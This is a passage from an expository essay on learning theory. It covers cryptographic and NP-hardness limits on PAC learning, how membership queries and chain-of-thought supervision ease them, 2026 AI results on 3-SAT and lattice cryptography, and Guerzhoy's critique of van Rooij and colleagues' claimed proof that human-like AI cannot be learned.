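The obstacle is computation rather than a shortage of examples. With 1,024-bit primes, p, q and e take up at most 4,096 bits, so by the finite-class formula about 57,000 examples are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. A learner with unlimited time would need only one, because each example includes N and e, and N has only one factorisation. If RSA is secure, an efficient learner does no better than chance with any polynomial number of examples.

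Cryptographers assume that RSA is hard to break for a typical key, so an efficient learner would fail on most of these decryption rules. But a formula from another source may not be hard to learn. The "and" rules for mushrooms are logical formulas too, and the elimination algorithm learns them easily.

### Hard in one form, easy in another

Earlier hardness results often fixed the form of the learner's answer, and some of them no longer hold when that form changes. For example, some rules join two "and" rules with an "or", such as "has a ring and a cap, or is white and spotted". Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that learning these rules is NP-hard if the learner must answer with a rule of the same form. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm solves them.

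The same rule can also be written as four conditions that must all hold: ring or white, ring or spotted, cap or white, cap or spotted. A learner that may answer with any collection of such two-part conditions can run the elimination algorithm on them, which is efficient but needs more examples. With 20 features and both tolerances at 0.05, the finite-class formula gives about 940 examples for the original form and about 11,000 for the two-part conditions.

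So a larger hypothesis class can make learning feasible. Kearns and Valiant ruled out this solution for the classes they studied. Their theorem holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, provided that a computer can apply that answer to new cases in polynomial time.

### Parity with and without noise

Parity rules show how small the difference between an easy learning problem and a hard one can be. A parity rule has a secret set of features and labels a mushroom poisonous if it has an odd number of them. Suppose there are three features, A, B and C. A mushroom with A and B is poisonous, one with B and C is poisonous, and one with all three is harmless. The first and third mushrooms differ only in C but have different labels, so C is in the secret set. B is not in the set, because the second mushroom would then have two of the secret features and be harmless. The first mushroom is poisonous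 and has only A and B, so A must be in the set.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the parity from examples for any number of features. With 1,000 features, 1,010 random examples leave only one possible parity with probability above 99.9 percent. Finding it takes about a billion elementary steps, which a laptop completes in seconds.

Now suppose that each label has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the first label in the example above is wrong, the same reasoning yields the set A and B instead of A and C. Elimination combines equations repeatedly, so a few wrong labels spread through the whole calculation. The examples still carry enough information to identify the true parity. Each label now provides about half a bit, and with roughly 2,100 examples the true parity will almost certainly fit better than any other. But there are 2^1000 parities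 to compare. Another method is to pick 1,000 examples at random and repeat until all of their labels are correct, which takes about 6 × 10^45 attempts on average. Hardness here refers to how fast the work grows with the number of features, so small cases can be easy. With 100 features, the same method takes only about 38,000 attempts.

The fastest known general algorithm, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in the early 2000s, takes about 2^(n/log n) time for n features, up to a constant in the exponent. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time algorithm is impossible. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe the hardness of this problem as a foundational assumption in cryptography. They write that it is still a central open question whether its hardness for typical instances follows from the worst-case hardness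 of some problem.

In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model, in which a learner sees averages instead of individual examples. It can ask for the average, over all cases, of any bounded quantity computed from a case and its label, and it receives the answer to within some tolerance τ. Such a learner provably cannot learn parity efficiently, even when the labels have no noise.

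The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all possible mushrooms. The squared correlations of a single quantity with all 2^n parities therefore add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/τ² parities can have a correlation with it above the tolerance τ. For all the others, the learner can get the same uninformative answer. With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.001, each question eliminates at most a million of about 10^30 parities, so the learner needs on the order of 10^24 questions. This argument uses no unproven assumption.

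Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters in a direction averaged over many examples. The theorem also applies to this training when the averages are imprecise, but it does not limit every kind of gradient training. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon showed in 2020 that training on single examples, with enough precision and a specially designed network, can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, though nobody trains networks of that design in practice.

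### What the hardness results assume

Except for the theorem on statistical queries, every result so far depends on a problem that researchers believe is hard but cannot prove is hard. The table adds two results that depend on other problems. In 2009, Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov used learning with errors (LWE), which resembles noisy parity but uses arithmetic modulo a larger number instead of odd and even, and has small errors in the sums instead of flipped labels. Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz used refuting random k-SAT, the task of certifying that a random set of logical constraints has no solution.

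| Problem assumed to be hard | What is then hard to learn | Fast quantum algorithm known? |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting RSA, or factoring certain numbers | Logical formulas, finite automata, shallow threshold circuits | Yes, Shor's algorithm |
| Inverting some one-way function | General circuits | No |
| Parity with noise | Parity with noise | No |
| LWE in its unstructured form | Rules that combine many linear cut-offs | No |
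| Refuting random k-SAT | "Or" combinations of many "and" rules | No |

The last row illustrates how learning and refuting are related. An efficient learner can also test whether a sample's labels follow a rule in its class. After training on half of the sample, it will predict the other half well if such a rule produced the labels, and no better than chance if coin tosses did. If no efficient test can distinguish these cases, no efficient learner exists. *On Learning vs. Refutation* also notes that the known result for this class is weak. Even under the strongest plausible conjecture about random k-SAT, the result rules out only learners that run in at most slightly more than polynomial time, while the best known algorithm takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of n.

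All these assumptions fail if P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A learner could then efficiently find a small circuit that fits its sample whenever one exists. But if P and NP differ, the assumptions aren't known to follow, because some instances of NP problems could be very hard while the typical instances that cryptography needs to be hard are easy. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, link P versus NP more closely to the hardness of learning with NP-hardness results that extend to PAC learning. Their proof still assumes a strong form of cryptography and a conjecture about the lengths of logical proofs.

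### The results of October and November 2026

AI systems overturned two beliefs about hard problems in the autumn of 2026. However, *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Lance Fortnow's post of 4 November 2026 on the Computational Complexity blog, lists P versus NP among the problems that AI has not solved.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of constraints that each involve three yes/no variables, takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm takes time of about

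2^(n · log log n / √(log n)),

up to a constant in the exponent and a polynomial factor. This is less than exponential, but only just. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant set to 1, the exponent for a million variables is still 97 percent of n.

The assumptions in the table only require that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, and the new running time is far from polynomial. Some of the problems had also been solvable in less than exponential time for years. Examples are factoring large numbers, using the standard method, and noisy parity, using the algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman.

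The new algorithm also does not speed up every problem that can be translated into 3-SAT. Fortnow points out that it offers no improvement on problems such as the travelling salesman, because translation adds too many variables. The same is true of noisy parity. With 1,000 features and 2,100 examples, a straightforward translation adds about a million variables for intermediate sums, and the algorithm would then be far slower than trying all 2^1000 parities.

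Some results in learning theory did assume the hypothesis, so their proofs no longer establish them. For example, Caleb Koch, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan used a version of the hypothesis in 2023 to show that building a small decision tree that approximates a given function takes more than polynomial time. Their conclusion may still be true, as Fortnow says of such consequences generally, but it needs a new proof.

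The November results concern LWE. Practical systems use structured versions, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, whose numbers follow an algebraic pattern that shortens keys. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of these versions that runs in quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concluded that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. In a later update, quoted in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026), Aaronson added that the running time also grows exponentially with the rank, the number of structured blocks in the problem. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the current American encryption standards gain strength by adding blocks, and even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking their smallest versions.

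Klivans and Sherstov's learning result relies on unstructured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured systems and no better classical attack on any mainstream lattice system. The panel adds that other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured systems. By contrast, a learning theorem that rested on Ring-LWE would now hold, at most, against learners without a quantum computer.

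Several other attacks run in slightly less than exponential time. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) gives an attack on unstructured LWE that takes time of about 2^(n/ln ln n) and works for certain sizes of modulus and error. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) adapts the method behind the October refutation to some structured versions of LWE. ChatGPT wrote this note with much prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. Both attacks are still far from polynomial time.

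Kearns and Valiant's own assumptions may be the next to be challenged. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, describes unpublished discoveries by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers, that led American agencies to urge a faster move from older systems such as RSA to post-quantum ones in early December. Nobody has announced an efficient way to factor large numbers on an ordinary computer. If someone did, the theorem would need a different assumption, and Kearns and Valiant show how to build the same argument on any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert without a secret key. The class of hard rules would then be whatever class of circuits can invert the function using that key.

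### Learners that ask questions

All these theorems concern a learner that receives random cases with their labels. Valiant's original learner could also ask for the labels of cases it chose, now called membership queries. These queries make noisy parity easy to learn, though as far as anyone knows it is intractable from random examples alone. The learner takes any mushroom, adds or removes one feature, and asks about both versions. Without noise, the label changes if and only if that feature is in the secret set. With 10 percent noise, the comparison is still right 82 percent of the time, and a majority vote over about 70 such pairs for each feature almost certainly recovers the whole secret set of a parity on 1,000 features.

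Dana Angluin (1987) gave the best-known result of this kind, for finite automata. Two beginnings of a string put an automaton in different states if adding the same continuation to both can make it accept one and reject the other. Angluin's algorithm uses membership queries to fill in a table with a row for each beginning and a column for each continuation. It treats beginnings with identical rows as the same state, builds an automaton from the table, and proposes it to a teacher, who either confirms it or returns a string on which it is wrong. Each such string reveals at least one more state, so the algorithm makes at most 49 wrong proposals for an automaton with 50 states. The algorithm can also check its proposals against a large enough random sample instead of asking the teacher.

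To learn which strings contain an even number of a's, the algorithm begins with the empty string, which the automaton accepts, and "a", which it rejects, so the two must lead to different states. The strings "b" and "aa" give the same result as the empty string under every continuation tried so far, so two states are enough, and the first automaton the algorithm proposes is correct.

Kearns and Valiant prove that several classes, including finite automata, are hard to learn from random examples. They note that the two results together show that membership queries make a learner strictly more powerful, if their cryptographic assumptions hold.

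Queries don't always help. In the RSA problem, a membership query amounts to asking the owner to decrypt a message the eavesdropper chooses, and some cryptosystems remain secure even then. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, uses such systems to show that general logical formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits and rules that combine several finite automata stay hard to learn with queries, under the same assumptions about RSA, factoring and related problems. A single automaton is easy to learn with queries.

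### Learners that see the steps

A teacher can also show the steps to an answer, which is called intermediate supervision. Suppose the secret set contains 500 of 1,000 features, and the teacher goes through them in a fixed order, recording after each one whether the number present so far is odd or even. The record changes at a step if that step's feature is present and stays the same if it is absent. For each step, the learner can compare these changes with all 1,000 features and keep the one that always matches. A wrong feature matches in half of the examples, so 40 examples identify all 500 features with a chance of error below one in a million.

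Noise also does little harm once the steps are given. If each recorded count is independently wrong 10 percent of the time, the right feature still matches in 82 percent of examples, and about 400 examples are enough. The method uses only averages, so it also works in the statistical query model, where parity provably cannot be learned efficiently without the steps.

Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved a general version of this in 2022 for neural networks that turn one sequence into another. They considered tasks that split into a polynomial number of simple subtasks, each of which depends on only a few earlier results. A network trained to produce the intermediate results as well as the answer can learn such a task efficiently, even where learning from answers alone is infeasible. Their main example is parity over a hidden set of bits. Eran Malach (2023) showed that even a linear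 model that predicts one symbol at a time can learn to carry out any efficient computation if its training data include suitable intermediate steps. Malach proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the number of intermediate steps it requires, as well as by the numbers of examples and operations.

Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025) put this into the PAC framework. Their learner seeks a rule for producing the next symbol from everything written so far. Applying the rule T times to a question yields a chain of thought, and the last symbol is the answer. If the class of next-symbol rules has VC dimension d, then, leaving aside accuracy and confidence, the number of examples grows as follows:

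- with answers only, in proportion to d · T, and for some classes no learner can do better;
- with the whole chain visible, in proportion to at most d · log T.

The difference comes from how many situations the learner has to consider. When the chains are visible, m examples contain m · T points at which the rule produced a symbol. A class of dimension d can behave in at most about (m · T)^d different ways on these points, and the logarithm of that number replaces ln|H| in the finite-class formula. When the chains are hidden and each symbol is a 0 or a 1, each question could have produced any of about 2^T partial chains, so the logarithm grows with T rather than with log T. For d = 100 and chains of 1,000 steps, the expression for hidden chains comes to 100,000 and the one for visible chains to about 1,000.

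The gain in computing time can be even larger. Suppose the next-symbol rule is a linear threshold, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a cut-off. When the learner sees the whole chain, each step gives it one inequality that the weights must satisfy, and standard methods solve such systems efficiently. Joshi and colleagues prove that learning from answers alone is intractable, assuming that threshold circuits are hard to learn. Kearns and Valiant's theorem implies that they are hard to learn if RSA is secure.

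They also describe a class of next-symbol rules that can imitate any computer program and can still be learned efficiently from chains. Searching through all programs of moderate length is infeasible from inputs and outputs alone, but a program's trace makes the search manageable because each line shows which instruction the program carried out. The trace has to be detailed enough, though, and it has to come from the program the learner is meant to learn.

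The class of RSA decryption rules is also hard to learn only while the key's owner hides the intermediate steps. Suppose the owner wrote out the decryption of 31 modulo 33. The record would show 31, then 25 after multiplying by 4, then 4 after multiplying by 16. Since 4 is 31² and 16 is 31⁴ modulo 33, anyone who saw the record could tell that d = 1 + 2 + 4.

*CoT Information* (2025) sharpens these bounds by measuring how much information the steps provide. At test time, only the learner's final answer counts, so its steps may contain mistakes. In the finite-class calculation, a bad rule now remains a candidate after an example only if it reproduces both the steps and the answer. If every bad rule gets a step or the answer wrong in half of all cases, about 36 examples are enough, compared with the 500 that the "and" rules needed. If bad rules always produce correct steps and only rarely get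 the final answer wrong, the steps don't reduce the number of examples needed.

*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) removes the factor log T when the chains are visible. According to *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the number of examples is then proportional to the VC dimension times the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension with the roles of rules and cases exchanged. The dual dimension can be exponentially larger than the ordinary one, so this bound is better for very long chains but can be worse for short ones. The online-learning paper improves the bound for some classes with a different measure of flexibility, based on how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examines whether learning to write a long chain is harder than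 learning to predict a single symbol, and applies bagging, a voting method that is optimal for ordinary PAC learning.

All of these results assume that every chain comes from one consistent rule. But one teacher may add a column of numbers from the top and another from the bottom, and no single next-step rule will fit both. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies examples from several thinkers who reach the same answers by different routes, where an adversary decides who is likely to explain which question. The paper proves hardness results in this setting, so steps written by many people may help much less than the bounds for a single teacher suggest. This matters for training on human text, which mixes methods and leaves out steps that the writers found obvious.

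### When nobody supplies the steps

Kearns and Valiant's theorem still applies to a learner that tries to invent intermediate steps from questions and answers alone, because it is still an algorithm that takes input-output pairs and returns a rule. If it learned to decrypt this way, it would break RSA. In the results above, the learner is helped by the information in the teacher's steps, which writing at length does not create.

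Given their assumptions, the theorems show that some short rules that run fast cannot be learned efficiently from input-output pairs alone, whatever the learner's design and however many examples it has. The argument that machine learning would need too much computation to reach general intelligence also requires human-like behaviour to be among those rules. Van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove this in 2024. The hardness of decryption does not establish it, because nobody has shown that a learner of ordinary human skills would have to solve a comparable problem.

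There is also reason to expect many human skills to be easier to learn than Kearns and Valiant's decryption rules. For those rules, being right even slightly more than half the time is as hard as breaking the code. When a learner can detect partial progress, it can need far fewer attempts. Suppose a task takes 20 steps with 10 options at each. Blind search faces 10^20 possible sequences. If the learner can tell after every second step whether it is on the right track, it needs at most 100 attempts for each pair of steps, or 1,000 in all. Valiant made a related suggestion in 1984, that people teach complicated concepts in stages. Which tasks let a learner detect partial progress is an empirical question, and a task that doesn't, and for which nobody knows the steps, could remain out of reach for a long time.

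Fortnow's experience suggests that such tasks are rarer than theorists once expected. In 2022 Fortnow predicted that advances in computing would bring most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptography. But he noted that machine learning still failed at adding up many numbers, and he thought AI was far from being able to fill in the details of informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI systems were finding the proofs themselves. Outside codebreaking, Fortnow now has trouble naming practical problems that would still require P = NP.

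## The 2024 claim to have proved that human-like AI cannot be learned

The argument from too much computation needs support for its premise that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, published what they describe as a proof of it. They directed the proof against the view that AGI is inevitable and close. They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle, but they claim that no machine learning method can find such a program in a realistic amount of time. They call the result the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to find one.

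### What the engineer has to work with

Dr. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The data pair situations with things a person might do in them, and Dr. Ingenia can keep drawing new pairs. The data contain no measurement errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias, whereas real training data come largely from the internet and lack context. Dr. Ingenia can freely use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists.

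The authors also allow for the possibility that this program runs quickly, so the difficulty lies in finding it.

These generous conditions are meant to set a lower bound on the task's difficulty. The argument is that if the task is infeasible even for Dr. Ingenia, it must also be infeasible for real engineers, who have worse data and fewer methods.

### AI-by-Learning

The formal version of Dr. Ingenia's task is called AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, and each behaviour is a string of some other fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the subset that people might show in situation s. A behaviour picked at random from B is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, which is the paper's definition of chance level.

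Dr. Ingenia receives a way of sampling from a distribution D of situations and behaviours, and a whole number K, which is the memory available for the finished program. The task is to find a program of at most K bits, carrying out some algorithm A, such that for a new situation s from D

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may be tiny, as long as they are non-negligible, which means they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The program can belong to any class Dr. Ingenia considers suitable, provided it is at least as expressive as simple neural networks, logical circuits or finite automata.

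Suppose there are eight possible behaviours and two of them are human-like in each situation, so chance level is 25 percent. With n = 100 and both margins equal to 1/n, Dr. Ingenia needs a method that produces a program that is right 26 percent of the time, and the method needs to succeed in only one attempt out of a hundred. Such a program would not behave like a person. The standard is deliberately low because a proof that even this is infeasible would also cover every stricter standard.

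### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the authors acknowledge has no special connection to human cognition. A solver can sample n-bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and receives a whole number k. It also has a promise that one of two cases holds:

- **Perfect:** some fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label.
- **Chance:** no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

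The solver must decide which case holds. With n = 100 and c = 0.9, a program in the chance case can beat a coin toss by at most about one part in 10^19. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so far apart. This answered a question the computer scientist Ker-I Ko had raised about thirty years earlier.

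Hirahara's proof uses randomised reductions, so a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. The Ingenia theorem therefore depends on the assumption that at least one problem in NP has no such algorithm, written NP ⊄ BPP. BPP is the class of yes/no problems that a fast algorithm can solve with high probability using random numbers.

Van Rooij and colleagues write that no fast method for AI-by-Learning "exists or can exist", but their proof depends on the assumption that some problems in NP have no fast randomised algorithm. This assumption is mild, and most theorists believe it, though it implies that P and NP differ. It is weaker than the assumptions behind Kearns and Valiant's theorem, because fast randomised algorithms for all of NP would break RSA and every other public-key system. The autumn 2026 results on 3-SAT and lattices do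 not refute it.

### The reduction

Suppose somebody had a fast method M for AI-by-Learning. They could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows.

1. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours. There are now two behaviours, of which one is right in each situation, so chance level is 1/2. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M on samples from the instance. It returns a program of at most k bits.
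3. Test this program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If the best program does clearly better than 1/2, answer "perfect". Otherwise, answer "chance".

In the perfect case, a good program exists, so at least a fraction δ(n) of M's runs must return a program that beats chance. With n = 100 and both margins equal to 1/100, about 460 runs give a 99 percent probability of at least one success. About 215,000 fresh samples per program are then enough to reliably distinguish 51 percent accuracy from 50 percent. In the chance case, no program of the permitted size is noticeably better than a coin toss, so nothing M returns is likely to pass the test.

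The numbers of runs and tests grow only polynomially with n. A fast M would therefore give a fast randomised solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara's theorem rules out if NP ⊄ BPP.

### How the proof depends on the memory limit

In Hirahara's theorem, the short program in the perfect case computes a parity rule. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination easily finds a rule that fits. The hard part is deciding whether a program of only k bits can express it.

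The proof therefore depends on the memory limit K. Elimination returns the rule as a list of n bits, each showing whether one position in the string belongs to the secret set. If K leaves room for this list and a few fixed instructions for using it, Dr. Ingenia can learn the parity rule in every perfect case that Hirahara's theorem supplies. These cases are hard only when the finished program has to be shorter than roughly the description of a single situation. If a situation takes a million bits to describe, the program has to fit into about 125 kilobytes. The latest AI models, with about a trillion parameters, are millions of times larger.

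Van Rooij and colleagues mention that Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, and that people who expect machine learning to produce AGI assume their approach will work for ever larger K. A modest amount of extra memory would remove the difficulty on the instances used in the paper's proof.

Some distributions stay hard to learn even with more memory. Kearns and Valiant's decryption rules are hard to learn even if the learner's program can be any polynomial length, so a version of the theorem without a tight memory limit holds under cryptographic assumptions. Nobody has shown that NP ⊄ BPP alone is enough to prove that version. Hirahara cites a result by Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao that a common type of reduction cannot show this unless the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes built on NP, collapses, which most theorists doubt.

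### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which can look human but are wrong in exponentially many situations. They draw the same conclusion about models of single capacities such as language, reasoning or perception, because each of these alone has to handle an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers cannot build a mind piece by piece, because a way to quickly learn and combine all the pieces would be a fast way of learning the whole.

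The paper still recommends that cognitive scientists use computation to state theories precisely and to check whether a proposed mental process could run in a feasible time. It objects to what it calls makeism, the belief that building a mind is possible and is enough to explain it.

They also argue that the apparent success of current AI fits their theorem, because systems that seem human-like in casual tests turn out to differ from humans in more rigorous ones. Anyone who finds an AI very human-like, they write, has not tested it critically enough. This makes their conclusion difficult to check, because every success can be attributed to poor testing.

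According to the paper, existing systems fail even the low standard of AI-by-Learning, which only requires doing slightly better than chance. We can check this against the formal definition by treating the beginning of a text as the situation and the next word as the behaviour. Only a small share of all words could plausibly come next, and language models choose one of these far more often than a random choice would. They therefore meet the standard easily, at least on written text.

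The theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex, so success at today's lengths doesn't refute it. For the same reason, the theorem cannot show that any existing system fails.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) found that van Rooij and colleagues use the symbol D for two different things. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they describe Dr. Ingenia's task, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a fast program can sample from. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's paper in 2026.

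The change of meaning matters at step 2 of the reduction, which runs M on an instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. The hard instances have no known connection to people. A method that could learn only human behaviour would do everything Dr. Ingenia wants, but it might return useless programs at this step. The reduction then could not use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction. As Guerzhoy notes, the appendix of the 2024 paper assumes a method that works "regardless of the distribution", which is far more than Dr. Ingenia needs.

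The proof that AI-by-Learning is hard works if D is arbitrary, but the problem is then the general one of learning from examples and isn't specific to AI. Nobody has shown that the problem is hard when D is human behaviour, which is the reading that fits the name.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning that has already succeeded. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace situations with photographs and behaviours with labels, and conclude that learning to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is intractable. But in 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton published a neural network that had learned to do this.

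Guerzhoy has a simpler example, which is learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This is easy for images of any size, but the same substitution would make it intractable. The example therefore avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a single dataset of limited size, to which a theorem about growing complexity does not apply.

The mistake also affects the claim to have found a lower bound. A simplified task gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one only if it is no harder in any respect. Clean data and a low standard for success make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than the real one, but having to succeed on every distribution makes it harder, and van Rooij and colleagues do not show that the easier conditions compensate for this.

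Guerzhoy compares their inference to arguing that a particular list of logical constraints must be hard to satisfy because the general problem is NP-complete. Some lists are easy to satisfy, such as those in which every constraint involves only two variables.

### The theorem that survives

The reduction does prove a result about arbitrary distributions. Here, a learning algorithm succeeds if it has a non-negligible probability of finding a fast program of at most K bits that beats chance by a non-negligible margin. If NP ⊄ BPP, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomized one, succeeds for every K and every distribution that a fast program can sample from and on which some fast program of at most K bits is always right.

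This means that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which learning theorists had known in other forms since the 1980s. The new version rests on a weaker assumption than the cryptographic results, but it limits the size of the learner's program. In a later paper, Guerzhoy says this result is different from the headline claim.

The surviving theorem counts against one argument that AGI is inevitable, which is that machine learning must eventually produce human-like AI because it can learn any function that is easy to compute. If the theorem's assumption holds, machine learning cannot learn every such function. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. But the theorem has no bearing on forecasts based on trends in the performance of AI systems, because they don't require every easily computed function to be learnable.

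Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to Guerzhoy. Two of them repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (van Rooij and Guest, 2026) without mentioning the objection. They write that the 2024 paper showed that scaling AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable, and that the sun will die before machine learning creates AGI. They therefore warn psychologists against replacing human participants with AI systems.

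The wording became more cautious before publication. In the preprint, van Rooij and Guest wrote that AI systems "cannot possibly approximate" human cognition and behaviour in any reliable way. The published article says that AI systems cannot "realistically" do so in a reliable and domain-general way. A footnote in the preprint already said that such systems may predict how people perform on well-defined tasks. The revised claim is easier to reconcile with what AI systems can do, but the theorem does not support it either, because it is still a claim about human behaviour in particular.

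Some of the article's other warnings don't depend on the theorem. One is that a system that predicts human behaviour accurately may still not explain it, just as people could predict the tides long before they could explain them.

### Whether the proof can be repaired

Guerzhoy leaves open whether a correct proof is possible, but argues that it would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour. The existing proof requires only that a fast program can sample from D, which doesn't exclude "people" who answer every question with meaningless strings or ignore the rules of chess while playing it. A correct proof would also have to deal with the great deal of structure in real situations and real behaviour, which a learner may be able to use.

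The 2024 paper does not prove that human behaviour is practically arbitrary, though a defender might argue that it is because people can do so many different things. Guerzhoy says that a proof of this would be very interesting.

A more specific version of this reply is that people can carry out any algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves assume that a person with pen and paper can, in principle, compute anything a computer can. If so, human behaviour includes functions that are hard to learn, such as decryption.

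Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads, because their working memory is small. If they write down the steps and the data include what they write, the function may become easy to learn, as it does with parity and RSA. If the data leave out something essential, learning may be impossible for a reason that has nothing to do with intelligence. For example, no learner, human or machine, could predict messages that somebody encrypts with a secret random key as long as the message. Guerzhoy adds that people may mostly use known algorithms or close variants of them. If the training data contain computer code for these algorithms, a learner doesn't have to rediscover them from inputs and outputs.

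This repair has a further problem, because AI-by-Learning only requires a program to beat chance on average over all situations. Suppose that every situation calls for a yes or a no, and that 99 percent of them are so hard that no learner can do better than guessing. A program that guesses on these and gets the remaining 1 percent right will score 50.5 percent overall, which passes because it is a non-negligible margin above chance. To prove AI-by-Learning intractable in this way, one would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is hard to learn, not just some of it.

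One could instead argue only that machine learning cannot acquire certain human abilities. Guerzhoy points out that these would have to be abilities whose learning is interesting in itself, and that it is easy to make any learning problem impossible by withholding the data needed to solve it.

Inductive bias is another obstacle to such a proof, although it is not the reason the existing one fails. A learner whose design suited human behaviour, as convolutional networks suit photographs, might succeed where blind search is hopeless. Guerzhoy knows of no proof that finding such a design is impossible, though perhaps nobody will ever find one.

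In the extreme case, a learner could be so biased that it ignores its data and always outputs the same program. If that program behaved like a person, the learner would immediately solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that such a program exists and allow it to be fast. Nobody knows how to write it, but in complexity theory a problem is tractable if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody can find that algorithm. In this sense, learning one fixed target can never be intractable if a fast program for it exists.

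A repaired theorem would therefore have to show that no single fast method can learn every behaviour in a large family of possible human behaviours, perhaps one for each person or culture that could have existed. It would also need a mathematical definition of which behaviours belong to the family.

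## Arguments that intelligence lies outside what PAC learning describes

The argument from misfit is that intelligence involves something PAC learning does not describe, such as understanding a sentence exactly or acting in a changing world. Unlike a repaired version of the 2024 proof, this argument does not need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour.

### Whether understanding can be approximately correct

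In The Gradient's *Machine Learning Won't Solve Natural Language Understanding*, Saba (2021) gives the example of someone asking a database for a retired BBC reporter who was based in an East European country during the Cold War. The program has to determine that "during the Cold War" describes when the reporter was based there, and that any East European country will do. Saba argues that because the speaker has one thought in mind, an interpretation of the question must be absolutely correct, so "probably approximately correct" methods are irrelevant to understanding. Saba accepts these methods for tasks such as summarising, which have no single right answer.

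But "approximately" in PAC theory refers to how often a rule is wrong, not how good each answer is. Every label is either right or wrong, and a rule with an error of 0.01 gives the right label in 99 percent of cases. The error can also be made smaller with more examples. For the "and" rules on 20 features, about 500 examples are enough for an ε of 0.05, and about 25,000 are enough for 0.001. Once ε is below the probability of the rarest case, a rule that meets the standard makes no mistakes.

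PAC learning theory cannot guarantee perfection from a limited sample when some cases are extremely rare. Human listeners have no such guarantee either. They misunderstand ambiguous sentences and ask speakers what they meant, so people would also fail a standard that allows no errors.

### What the compression theorem says

Saba also offers what the essay calls a formal proof. Learning is possible only if the data can be compressed. Speakers leave out whatever they expect listeners to know already, so understanding a sentence means uncompressing it. Saba concludes that machine learning and language understanding are incompatible.

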